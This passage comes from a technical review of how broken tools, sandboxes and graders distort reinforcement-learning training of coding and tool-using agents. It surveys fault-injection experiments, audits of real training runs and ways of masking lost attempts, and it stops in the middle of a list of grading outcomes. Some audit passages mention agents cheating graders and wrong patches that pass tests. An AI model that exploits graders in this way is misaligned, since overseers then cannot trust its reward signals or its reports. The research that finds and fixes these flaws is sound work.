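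More computing power makes up for some of the damage from random errors. In one of Mitsuhashi and colleagues' tests, the larger model did better with 30 percent errors of both kinds and 64 attempts per problem than with a perfect grader and four attempts. But the gap to a perfect grader persisted when the number of attempts was the same. Their runs used a KL penalty, which in theory makes part of the damage permanent, so the gap does not disprove the theory that random errors only slow learning.

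The claim that models tolerate 40 percent wrong verdicts came from a model that already had most of the skill and from errors that changed at random, so it doesn't hold as a general rule. There is better evidence that such errors do little harm at rates up to about 20 percent, at least when they affect all attempts at a problem together. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will affect an agent that can learn to exploit it.

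The finding that systematic false negatives only delay learning is also limited, because the models only had to give up things that arithmetic doesn't require. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the agent can't learn that subject. They did not test a grader that rejects a useful habit, such as running the full test suite before submitting a patch.

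## Controlled experiments with tools and sandboxes that fail during training

An agent planning a trip or repairing a program can lose its reward before grading begins because a tool returns an error or the sandbox crashes partway through. In most experiments on these faults, the grader works correctly, so the reward accurately reflects what the agent produced. However, what the agent produced depends partly on whether its tools happened to work.

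Some researchers inject these faults during training to measure the damage, others because they expect the agent to become more robust. Both groups found what they expected, using fairly similar faults.

### An error message during travel planning

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips of several days. The agent has six tools, which look up cities, distances, flights, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a local database. A plan succeeds only if it obeys every common-sense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every user constraint, such as the budget.

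Wu and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,198 successful sessions by a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 synthetic requests, with eight attempts at each. During this second stage, some tool calls, chosen at random, returned an error message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied the share of failed calls from 0 to 10 percent between runs and tested every final agent with working tools.

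Without injected errors, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 12.2 to 48.2 percent. At error rates up to 5 percent, the final success rate changed only slightly. At 10 percent, training was slower and less stable, and the agent ended up clearly worse on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the agent from completing successful plans, so it had too few rewards to learn from.

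The harm these errors did is a little surprising, because a second call to the same tool would have worked nine times out of ten. But nothing in the error message indicates that the fault is temporary or that the agent should try again. The prompt also instructs the agent to treat all tool output as authoritative and complete, so an agent that follows this instruction might conclude that it can no longer search for flights. It would then have to leave out the flight or invent one, and the evaluation penalises both.

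The run with 10 percent errors learned more slowly, and all runs had the same number of training steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### How a small fault rate reaches many attempts

Suppose each tool call fails with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance that an attempt with $n$ calls meets at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The sessions that the TravelPlanner model imitated averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, an error rate of 5 percent per call means that about 38 percent of attempts contain at least one error, and a 10 percent rate means that about 62 percent do. Training therefore tolerated more disruption than the 5 percent figure suggests.

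Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, ran a similar test to motivate their system for recovering from failures during training. They took the published code of GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents, and injected faults with a probability of 0.5 percent. The faults affected about 8.98 percent of trajectories and visibly changed the validation curves. Setting the formula equal to this share gives the number of steps:

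$$1-0.995^n = 0.0898 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.9102}{\ln 0.995} \approx 19$$

The two percentages are therefore consistent if a typical attempt had about 19 steps. The table shows the share of attempts with at least one fault for other attempt lengths and fault rates.

| Fault rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
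| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

Keeping the share of affected attempts at 9 percent in 200-turn sessions, like those in KAT-Coder's training, would require a fault rate of about one in 2,100 steps. At that share, more than half of GRPO groups of eight contain at least one affected attempt, which can distort the scores of the whole group.

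The formula also implies that a fault with the same probability at every step affects long attempts more often than short ones. Suppose that 1 percent of steps have a fault, and that any fault ruins the attempt, so the trainer records a zero. Without faults, a careful method that takes 50 steps would solve 60 percent of tasks, and a quick method that takes 10 steps would solve 45 percent. About 61 percent of the careful attempts escape a fault, compared with 90 percent of the quick ones, so the careful method earns a reward in 36 percent of attempts and the quick one in 41 percent. The agent learns to prefer the quick method, so random faults in single steps create a systematic bias toward short attempts.

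This doesn't happen if the agent can recover from a fault at little cost. In TravelPlanner, one failed call need not ruin the plan.

### When the agent reads a sandbox fault as part of the task

Zhou and colleagues also give an example of a fault that misled the model. They injected an out-of-memory traceback, the error report a program prints when it runs out of memory, into a coding task whose program had a semantic bug (an error in its logic). The traceback reached the model as ordinary output, so the model concluded that the task involved a memory problem. It changed its next action to match and did not uncover the real bug.

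An engineer would call this a loud fault because it produced a detailed error report. But the agent couldn't tell whether the report was about the program or the sandbox, so it effectively received false information about the task. If such an attempt fails, the zero reward is correct for the patch, but the update also discourages the sensible steps the agent took before the fault. If the attempt succeeds anyway, the update encourages the agent to chase memory problems that don't exist. This single example doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

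When a sandbox dies in the middle of a command, it may be unclear whether the command finished, stopped partway, or had no effect. Repeating the command is safe only if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, creating a folder if it doesn't exist yet is safe to repeat, but adding a line to a file is not, because the line could be added twice.

Trainers can avoid this uncertainty by restarting the whole attempt in a fresh container, but that takes a lot of time. Zhou and colleagues found that the median attempt lasted 460.8 seconds. When containers failed in 1 percent of steps, restarting made collecting a batch of attempts take 48.7 percent longer on average.

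Restarting can also skew the training data toward short attempts. At this fault rate, a 50-step attempt has a 39 percent chance of being discarded, and the model may take a shorter route the next time. The finished batch then contains more short attempts than the model would produce in a working environment, even though every reward in the batch is correct.

Between actions, Belayer saves a copy of the sandbox's files and running processes, along with the conversation so far. After a failure, it restores the latest complete copy in a new container, and the model continues from there. The model generates new actions instead of repeating the old ones, and no half-finished command remains in the container.

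Saving a copy takes time, so Belayer does it while the model writes its next response and the container is otherwise idle. It makes a copy only if the work at risk, weighted by the chance of a failure, exceeds the expected delay. With this method, the same failure rate lengthened collection by only 1.5 percent.

To check that the copies were correct, Zhou and colleagues killed containers at random moments during scripted sequences of actions. Belayer restored a copy in 530 of the 593 interrupted sequences and restarted the other 63 from the beginning. All 593 finished with the same files and program state as an undisturbed run. These tests measured recovery and speed, so apart from the validation curves they provide little evidence about learning. Belayer also handles only detected failures. It doesn't cover sandboxes that keep running but return false output, or changes to services outside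 the container.

### Faults injected to help the agent

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in deliberately imperfect environments. Meituan argues that agents trained with clear instructions and reliable tools do badly when real users are vague and real tools fail. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues, some of whom work at Meituan, describe a very similar method in more detail and test it on smaller models.

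Both call the deliberate disturbances "noise". In the version by Chen, Cai and colleagues, user noise makes a request ambiguous, inconsistent or full of irrelevant details. Tool noise takes four forms:

- Failure: the tool returns an error.
- Incomplete output: part of the result is missing.
- Misleading output: the result contains incorrect or inconsistent information.
- Redundant output: the result contains unnecessary details.

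A language model writes these disturbances during training. Both teams allow noise to make a task harder but not impossible. Otherwise, an agent could do everything right and still score zero. For user noise, Chen, Cai and colleagues change only the simulated user's behavior, not the underlying goal.

The difficulty rises as the agent improves. Training starts without noise, and Chen, Cai and colleagues then disturb some of the attempts at each task and leave the rest clean. They track the gap between the two success rates:

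$$\Delta = \text{success rate without noise} - \text{success rate with noise}$$

When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, they make the noise more severe and apply it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

The trainer also scores clean and noisy attempts separately. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy ones does. If the trainer compared all eight together, the noisy success would get an advantage of +1 and each noisy failure −1. When it compares the noisy attempts only with each other, the success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The agent is therefore rewarded more for succeeding with a faulty tool and penalized less for failing with one. This method requires labels showing which attempts contained a fault. Those labels exist when researchers inject the faults, but not when a fault is accidental and silent.

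The table compares these agents with ones trained by reinforcement learning without noise. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel, and τ²-Bench covers customer service. Each cell shows the average success rate in percent on the clean test, then on the noisy test. The rows for Qwen3 come from Chen, Cai and colleagues.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
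|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat, VitaBench | 10.0 / 6.3 | 28.6 / 13.3 | 29.3 / 20.5 |
| LongCat, τ²-Bench | 78.8 / 58.8 | 87.1 / 62.2 | 88.2 / 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, VitaBench delivery tasks | 13.8 / 11.8 | 21.3 / 16.0 | 22.3 / 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, VitaBench delivery tasks | 23.0 / 19.5 | 27.3 / 23.8 | 29.0 / 28.8 |

In these rows, noise during training adds about 5 to 7 points on noisy tests and 1 or 2 points on clean ones. The disturbances in the noisy tests are similar to those in training, so the results don't show how the agents would handle an unfamiliar fault. The gains on clean tests are small, but they suggest that this kind of noise did no harm. Chen, Cai and colleagues list tasks from the same two benchmarks in their training data. That may have raised the scores of all their trained agents, but it wouldn't explain the difference between them.

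In one retail task, a user wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools intermittently produced errors and corrupted fields. The untrained Qwen3-8B found the right orders but then recommended desk lamps and never processed the return. The noise-trained agent completed both returns. The noise-trained agent solved 23 retail tasks that the untrained model did not. In 78 percent of them, the untrained model gathered the right information but never took the decisive action. Because the comparison is with an untrained model rather than an agent trained without noise, some of this improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general.

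### What separates useful from harmful injection

Chen, Cai and colleagues also tried applying noise to every training attempt instead of at most half. On delivery tasks with working tools, Qwen3-8B then scored 14.8 percent, barely above the untrained model's 13.8 percent and well below the 21.3 percent it reached after training without noise. It also did worse on the noisy test than it did after noise-free training. Removing the gradual schedule had a much smaller effect, reducing the score with working tools from 22.3 to 21.5 percent.

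The clean attempts therefore seem to matter a lot. They probably give the agent enough successes to learn from, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of the damage in TravelPlanner. The numbers also roughly agree, since TravelPlanner agents did worse when about 62 percent of attempts contained an error but not at 38 percent, and Chen, Cai and colleagues stopped at 50 percent. This may be a coincidence, because a misleading answer and a "not available" message are not equally hard to deal with. The experiment with noise in every attempt may also have changed two things at once, because the schedule depends on a gap that can't be measured without clean attempts.

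The choice of test also explains some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues tested their agents only with working tools, so any skill at handling errors would not have shown up in the scores. In the noise experiments, most of the benefit appeared on the noisy tests.

Random fault injection also leaves to chance whether an agent can recover. An agent that simply retries looks competent if the fault disappears on the next call and incompetent if it persists. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance what each attempt requires. In one scenario, the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In another, one tool is blocked for the whole attempt and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and hand the task to a human.

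Apart from these blocks, each call has a 40 percent chance of a random fault, with at most five faults per attempt and two in a row from the same tool. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of clean and disturbed attempts at retail tasks. On new tasks with faults, its success rate rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent. With working tools, the rate barely changed, from 64.3 to 64.5 percent. The comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the model would have improved if it had trained only with working tools.

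Written advice helped more than training did. When Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave the untrained model a list of alternative tools, rules for recovery and estimates of how often attempts recover from each error, it solved 36.9 percent of the tasks with faults. With both training and advice, the model solved 40.8 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of information about how to handle errors, which a few paragraphs of text could supply.

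Injecting faults is useful only if training also rewards the right response to them. In the scenario with every route blocked, the agent should stop, but Chen, Nguyen and colleagues don't reward stopping because they worried that doing so would teach the agent to give up too early on solvable tasks. An agent that stops correctly can earn only partial credit for earlier steps, so the reward alone can't teach it when to stop.

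Meituan similarly adds noise to tool responses but tries to keep faults out of the data that determine the agent's reward. Its environments contain many tools that share a database, and adding tools carelessly can make the database inconsistent. Correct actions may then fail, and the agent gets a penalty for a valid solution. To prevent this, Meituan adds a tool only when the data it depends on already exists.

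Agents can learn something untrue about real faults even from well-designed fault injection. In *Bench2Robust*, an injected timeout always means the call did not run, so the agent can safely retry. But a real payment call may time out after the payment has gone through, and an agent that has learned to retry immediately could pay twice.

### Tool output that is wrong but looks right

Most of the faults in these experiments come with an error message. The same is true in *PALADIN* (2025), which uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. It cuts recorded tool-use sessions at the point of an error and uses GPT-5 to write a recovery, which the agent then learns to imitate. There is much less evidence about training with tools that return false information without reporting an error.

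Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, come closest to isolating such a fault. Their agents used a search engine to answer factual questions and were rewarded mainly for matching the known answer. When the search engine returned random passages, the agents learned to stop searching and ended up performing worse. With a weak but working search engine, they searched often but inefficiently.

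The agent lost the useful habit of searching, even though its final answers were scored correctly. Avoiding search made sense in the training environment, where it was a waste of time, but is a mistake wherever search works. A faulty tool can therefore change what an agent learns without any scoring errors, if the fault makes one way of working useless. This experiment is an extreme case because every search result was random, and a model can easily recognise an irrelevant passage. An old price or a wrong date in an otherwise normal result is much harder to spot.

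Two of the robustness studies do include subtler errors. Chen, Cai and colleagues use misleading output as one of their four kinds of tool noise, and *Bench2Robust* includes partial, stale and factually wrong results. In these cases, the tool carries out the request normally, and only the answer the agent sees is altered. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report that the gain from training over written advice alone was larger for factual errors than for several kinds of explicit service error. So agents may be able to learn some caution about false output.

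They can do so only if they have something to check the output against. In one version of the retail tasks, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues added five tools that retrieve the same data another way, such as by product name instead of identifier. These tools resemble the second source of information that Everitt and colleagues' theory requires. But both studies mix false output with explicit errors during training, so we can't tell from their overall scores what effect either has alone. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted observations during training, but they studied whether the fault was visible in the telemetry, not what the agent learned from it.

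None of these studies varies only the rate of plausible false output and compares the results with training on correct output. TravelPlanner would suit such a test. Suppose its flight tool returned a wrong price in 5 percent of calls, while the evaluation used the true prices. An agent that trusted the tool, as its prompt instructs, would sometimes exceed the budget and lose its reward. If a second call returned the right price, the agent might learn to check prices twice. If every call returned the same wrong price, it might learn to avoid flights whose listed prices are often wrong, or to leave a larger margin in every budget. If the evaluation took its prices from the same faulty tool, the plan would pass, and there would be no sign of the error in the agent's behavior or the training log.

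## Audits of real training runs: how often environments break

Audits of ordinary training runs and their tasks can measure how often environments fail on their own. Fault-injection experiments can't, because the researchers choose the fault rate. Few teams publish figures from such audits. Those that do have usually repaired several faults at once, so their figures are better evidence of how common faults are than of how much harm each one does.

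### The KAT-Coder audit

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (July 2026) links failed training runs to a measured rate of environment faults. While the team was training the earlier model KAT-Coder-V2, training often crashed, and even more often the reward rose very slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning its settings and trying new variants. An audit of a sample of early trajectories then found that roughly 16 percent contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, not the model.

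Full disks caused many of these failures. Each task needs a container image (a packaged copy of its software), and training fetched many large images at once. At peak times the disks were about 95 percent full, and the machines deleted old files almost continuously to make room. Sandboxes became so slow that 6 to 7 percent of all attempts timed out and were invalid. The slowdown is a timing fault that becomes an omission when the timeout expires. The team now removes images early if the next steps are unlikely to need them. Disk use fell to about 60 percent, and invalid attempts fell below 1 percent.

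A bug in the team's own software caused a silent value fault of about the same size. When a remote sandbox started, the software set environment variables (settings that other programs read), and these could override the system's own. Some verifiers then read the wrong settings and gave wrong verdicts on 6 to 7 percent of samples, in effect flipping the reward. Fixing the bug brought the error rate below 1 percent as well.

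The worst single fault was a misalignment at the sandbox boundary, which could leave the observations from about 40 later steps empty, or a fifth of what the agent sees in a 200-turn session. The team does not report how often this fault occurred.

After the repairs, the overall rate of wrong sandbox feedback fell from about 16 percent to below 2 percent, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. That improvement is surprisingly large if the faults struck at random. If 6.5 percent of attempts time out and get a zero, and the grader flips 6.5 percent of the remaining verdicts, Youden's index is about 0.81. For a task of medium difficulty, the equation of Rad and colleagues then predicts learning at about 81 percent of normal speed, which would delay training but not make it collapse.

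The faults may therefore not have been random. If the wrong variables flipped every verdict on a few kinds of task, the index for those tasks would be −1, and training would have made the agent worse at them. Timeouts may also have come in bursts that ruined whole batches. The equation doesn't cover empty observations, because they aren't grading errors. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes to the training system, such as the gateway that removed mismatched tokens. The KwaiKAT Team reports only before-and-after figures, with no control run, and doesn't give the size of the audited sample. An audit can count only the failures that the auditors recognise, so the true rate was probably higher than 16 percent.

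*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* recommends fixing the environment before anything else if more than 5 percent of episodes fail. This is a rule of thumb with no published data behind it, from Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. The failure rate in KAT-Coder's early runs was about three times this threshold.

### Faults in 147 environments

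In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited a much wider range of environments while training a 120-billion-parameter model on tasks from software engineering to finance and games. The model runs as a team of up to nine agents sharing a workspace. Every one to three days, the researchers searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for errors and things that should never happen, such as two final results in one session or a reward that isn't a finite number. They made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments during the run.

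Many of these fixes were meant to stop agents from cheating. The table lists the others, with failures classified by the definitions above.

| Problem | Likely failure class | Environments with a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Server stalls, memory limits and other failures that end a session | Crash or timing | 49 |
| The grader scores repeated submissions again | Byzantine: one attempt, several verdicts | 48 |
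| Wrong grading or impossible tasks | Value | 34 |
| An input that the grader never scored ends the episode | Value | 24 |
| Agents interfere with each other's files, counters or grading | Timing | 24 |
| Results hidden from the agent, or honest work blocked | Omission or value | 23 |
| A language model used as grader times out or gives no verdict | Timing or omission | 11 |
| Unstable task lists or empty prompts | Value | 3 |

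A third of the 147 environments needed a fix for failures that end a session, and almost a quarter needed one for wrong grading or impossible tasks. These counts don't show how many sessions each fault affected, because an environment with one bad task counts as much as one that failed every hour. Interference between agents mainly affects teams that share a workspace. Protections against cheating caused some of the cases where honest work was blocked.

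Zarov and colleagues conclude that false zeros are worse than lost sessions, partly because false zeros correlate with the agents' behaviour and so bias learning. This observation is valuable because it comes from a real run, but they don't report how strong the correlation was.

### Sandbox outages at Amazon

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs over two weeks in October 2026. The paper groups the runs into four campaigns. In the table, an attempt is one start of an agent session, and each retry counts as a new attempt.

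| Campaign | Runs | Attempts | Attempts without a logged sandbox failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 81,102 | 99.73% |
| B | 16 | 42,409 | 96.98% |
| C | 35 | 453,155 | 91.16% |
| D | 39 | 1,036,028 | 69.5% (obtained a sandbox) |

The low figure for campaign D comes from outages in twelve of its 39 runs. In the other 27, 99.7 percent of attempts to obtain a sandbox succeeded. The totals imply that only about 42 percent succeeded in the twelve, all of which had trouble with the cluster service that must approve each new sandbox. Every refused attempt led to a retry, which lowered the percentage further. An average failure rate can therefore describe individual runs poorly.

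These are crash faults that the trainer detects. It retries the session and never records a zero, so an outage takes up time but doesn't give the agent a false reward.

The same service also had a silent value fault. A small program in each sandbox runs the agent's commands and reports whether they succeeded. If this report arrived in two pieces, the version used in all four campaigns could report a failed command as a success, so agents could have seen failing tests reported as passing. When Yan and colleagues reproduced the fault, all 200 failing commands came back as successes. They can't tell from the records how often this happened during training, although they could estimate the rate of visible failures quite precisely.

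### Tests that reject correct work or accept wrong work

A verdict can be wrong even if the sandbox works. Many coding tasks come from GitHub, where developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Such tests may require a detail that the task description omits, or miss part of the bug. Before adding a task to a collection, its makers usually check only that the original fix passes and the unrepaired code fails, which can't reveal either problem. KAT-Coder's builders also check that the tests run, but they accept any environment that finds more than 90 percent of the expected tests, so a few may be missing.

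Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the training set SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* Two AI models compared each condition in the tests with the task description. If either model suspected a problem, coding agents wrote another fix that followed the description. The researchers counted the task as faulty only if its tests rejected such a fix. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if a runnable example showed that it broke something that had worked before.

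*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined solutions that had passed tests and entered the training data of two open coding agents. Rajan ran them alongside the reference fixes, and AI models judged the differences.

Other audits examined evaluation benchmarks, whose makers build tasks in much the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cover SWE-Bench Pro. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

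| Collection and use | Sample | Finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, training (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,001 tasks | Tests reject a correct fix | 55% |
| SWE-Gym, training (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,854 passing patches | Patch is wrong | 26% |
| SWE-smith, training (Rajan) | 873 accepted solutions | Solution is wrong | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym, training (Rajan) | 485 accepted solutions | Solution is wrong | 5.4% |
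| SWE-bench Verified, evaluation (OpenAI, cited by Rajan) | 138 hard tasks | Tests reject a correct fix | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, evaluation (OpenAI) | 731 tasks | Task is broken | 27.4% by AI-assisted review, 34.1% by engineers |
| SWE-Bench Pro, evaluation (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*) | The same 731 tasks | Repaired or removed | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, evaluation (Buchanan and colleagues) | 89 tasks | Task is defective | 31% |

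The rates depend a lot on the definition of a fault. OpenAI closely examined only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so it could not have found more than 39 percent of SWE-Bench Pro broken. The team behind the second version also repaired tasks that OpenAI would not have called broken. The 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hard, and faulty tests can make a task look hard. The SWE-Gym figure may be somewhat too high, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspected conditions without seeing the verdicts, they agreed that the description left the matter open in only 33.

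Zhang and colleagues also tested how much these faults affect training. They used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original SWE-Gym tasks or 512 audited ones of matching difficulty, with three seeds for each set. They had removed tasks with obvious defects from the original set, but 142 (28 percent) of the 512 tasks in it still had tests that rejected correct fixes. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

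Differences of this size can arise by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Using three seeds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chance is a less likely explanation here because every model trained on audited tasks improved more than every model trained on original ones, averaged over the two benchmarks.

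The faulty tasks that the model never solved had little influence. They made up 11 percent of the groups of attempts but less than 1 percent of the groups with unequal rewards, which are the only ones that GRPO learns from. Replacing all never-solved tasks with easier ones produced no overall gain. But faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups with unequal rewards. One of these tasks required a deprecation warning without specifying the text. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only two passed, both using the original developers' exact sentence. Four others failed only because of their wording, so the update favoured reproducing a sentence that was not in the task.

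This probably explains part of the gain from auditing. The audited set also had hard tasks that the model could learn to solve, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Wrong patches that passed the tests seemed to matter less. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of these patches, and benchmark scores did not detectably change. But the benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could not have shown whether the model was writing fewer of them.

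### Resource limits and infrastructure noise

A correct fix can also pass in one sandbox and fail in another. Yan and colleagues ran the reference fixes for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different settings. The verdict changed for 15 of them, in 11 cases because the sandbox had no outbound network access. In SWE-Gym, the verdict depended on such settings for 115 of 2,401 tasks, or 4.8 percent. In another check, 22 tasks ran out of memory with 8 gigabytes but passed with 16. If a training run uses the wrong setting, correct fixes for these tasks will fail every time.

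Most research on such infrastructure noise concerns evaluation rather than training. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic showed in 2026 that infrastructure configuration alone can shift scores on agentic coding tasks. In Buchanan and colleagues' own audit, 29 percent of the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks had environment problems, mostly because the original resource limits were too tight. In some cases, even the reference solution hit the memory or disk limit.

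Time limits had a large effect on comparisons between harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With the default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in another. More time closed this gap, and it cut a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to 5, because attempts in the slower harness had been running out of time. These experiments don't test what an agent would learn from such a limit during training.

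Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from an evaluation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for this reason.

### Whether repairs improve the agent

The largest reported gain from a more reliable environment comes from *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trained agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. While silent faults were corrupting the environment, the agents' task completion rate levelled off at about 47 percent. After the researchers stabilised the environment, similar runs reached 73 to 74 percent. The runs were not identical, so the faults may not account for all of the difference.

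Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, found almost no benefit from reducing a more visible fault, command timeouts. They trained three small coding models in ordinary containers and in a lighter sandbox they built. Commands hit the 60-second limit 0.83 to 0.93 times per attempt in the containers and 0.31 to 0.39 times in the sandbox. Final scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 0.6 points, and the sandbox did not always score higher. The agents probably caused some of these timeouts themselves, and training lasted only about 100 updates, so a slow effect might not have shown.

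In a controlled comparison at Amazon, an attempt to improve grading coincided with worse results. Yan and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance, then trained six pairs of models for 150 steps. In each pair, one run used the original grading system and the other used a modified one. The modified system checked all tasks beforehand, reused grading sandboxes after inspecting them for leftover changes, and required a password-like token for access to them. The check excluded three training tasks, two of which had tests that accepted an empty patch.

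The runs with these changes scored 2.3 points lower on new tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.2 points. The cause is unclear. The modified system often made attempts wait for a grading sandbox, which may have affected which attempts finished in time for each update. The two versions also trained on slightly different tasks. The cause of the change in KAT-Coder's before-and-after figures is also unclear, because its team changed several things at once.

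## Reporting a fault or carrying on: how training systems handle broken environments

Even a repaired environment loses some attempts to faults, so a trainer needs a rule for attempts that end without a trustworthy verdict. Distributed systems need similar rules for handling errors, and mistakes in them have caused serious failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five large data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92 percent of the catastrophic cases, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error, and the code that received the signal handled it wrongly. Many of the mistakes were trivial. Some error handlers were empty or only wrote a line to a log, and others still contained a programmer's note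 to finish them later.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a different problem in large cloud systems, where a component is neither working properly nor clearly dead, so it can look healthy to one part of the system and faulty to another. A failure detector may get prompt replies from a server and list it as healthy while the programs that depend on it suffer long delays. Nothing then triggers the recovery code, however well it is written.

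Training runs can go wrong whether or not the environment reports a fault. A trainer that catches a crash and records a zero turns a correct error report into a false reward. KAT-Coder's nearly full disks were closer to a gray failure, because the sandboxes kept running but were too slow to finish. A fail-loud design has to report faults, and the trainer also has to act on those reports correctly, which is easy to get slightly wrong.

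### One lost attempt in a group of eight

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one task under GRPO. Four pass the tests, three fail, and a server crash ends the eighth before the tests run. The table shows the advantages under four ways of treating the lost attempt. It uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts counted.

| Treatment of the lost attempt | Each correct attempt | Each wrong attempt | Lost attempt |
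|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fill in the average of the other seven | +0.93 | −1.23 | 0 |
| Score it as 0, compute advantages, then leave it out of the update | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Leave it out before computing anything | +0.87 | −1.15 | 0 |

Scoring the crash as zero penalizes the lost attempt as much as a real failure, though the attempt may well have been correct. Filling in the average reward gives the lost attempt an advantage of 0, but it inflates the advantages of the other seven because adding a value exactly at the mean lowers the standard deviation. The standard deviation falls from 0.495 to 0.463, and the other advantages grow by about 7 percent. If crashes destroyed half of the group, the surviving advantages would be 41 percent too large.

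*Explore More, Drift Less* points out that the third treatment leaves the false zero in the group's mean and standard deviation. This mistake is easy to make because the lost attempt no longer affects the update directly. The fourth treatment removes the false zero from the mean and standard deviation too. Nobody knows what the lost attempt would have scored, but the masked values lie between the correct values if it had passed (+0.77 and −1.29) and if it had failed (+1 and −1).

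A false zero does the most damage in a group where every other attempt succeeds. Without the false zero, all advantages would be zero and the group would drop out of the update. If one attempt in such a group of $n$ crashes and is scored as zero, it gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{n-1}$. *Explore More, Drift Less* used groups of 32, for which this is −5.57, and by the end of training its agent solved more than 99 percent of its training attempts. At that stage, a random crash rate of 1 percent would put at least one false failure into about 27 percent of the groups that should have been all correct. False zeros would then make up a large part of the remaining training signal. Masking the crashed attempts keeps these groups out of the update.

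Masking does cost data. A group is informative only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives the chance of an informative group as

$$P = 1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with a 5 percent success rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34 percent with eight attempts and 81 percent with 32. If faults remove a quarter of the attempts at random, these chances fall to 26 and 71 percent. Random losses therefore slow learning on hard tasks even when the trainer handles them correctly, but they don't teach the agent anything false.

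### Separating "failed" from "not judged"

The trainer can mask an attempt only if it can detect that the verdict is missing. In *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for iCoder, a 27-billion-parameter model that designs digital circuits and writes programs for graphics processors. OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, ran the training experiments within limits set by human experts and revised the reward rules several times after finding false verdicts.

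The circuit tasks use a testbench, a program that simulates the circuit and checks its behaviour. Some testbenches stopped before finishing their checks. Because they printed no failure message, the grader counted the run as a success, so a circuit could earn the full reward without passing the checks.

Other errors went the opposite way. In one set of tasks, the testbench tried to open an input file that didn't exist and failed before it reached the agent's circuit. In another, the installed simulator was the wrong version and supported different language features. Neither failure contained any information about the agent's work.

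The final rule for circuit tasks has three outcomes:

- 1, if the official test software explicitly confirms that the circuit behaves correctly.
- 0, if the grader judges the circuit and it fails.
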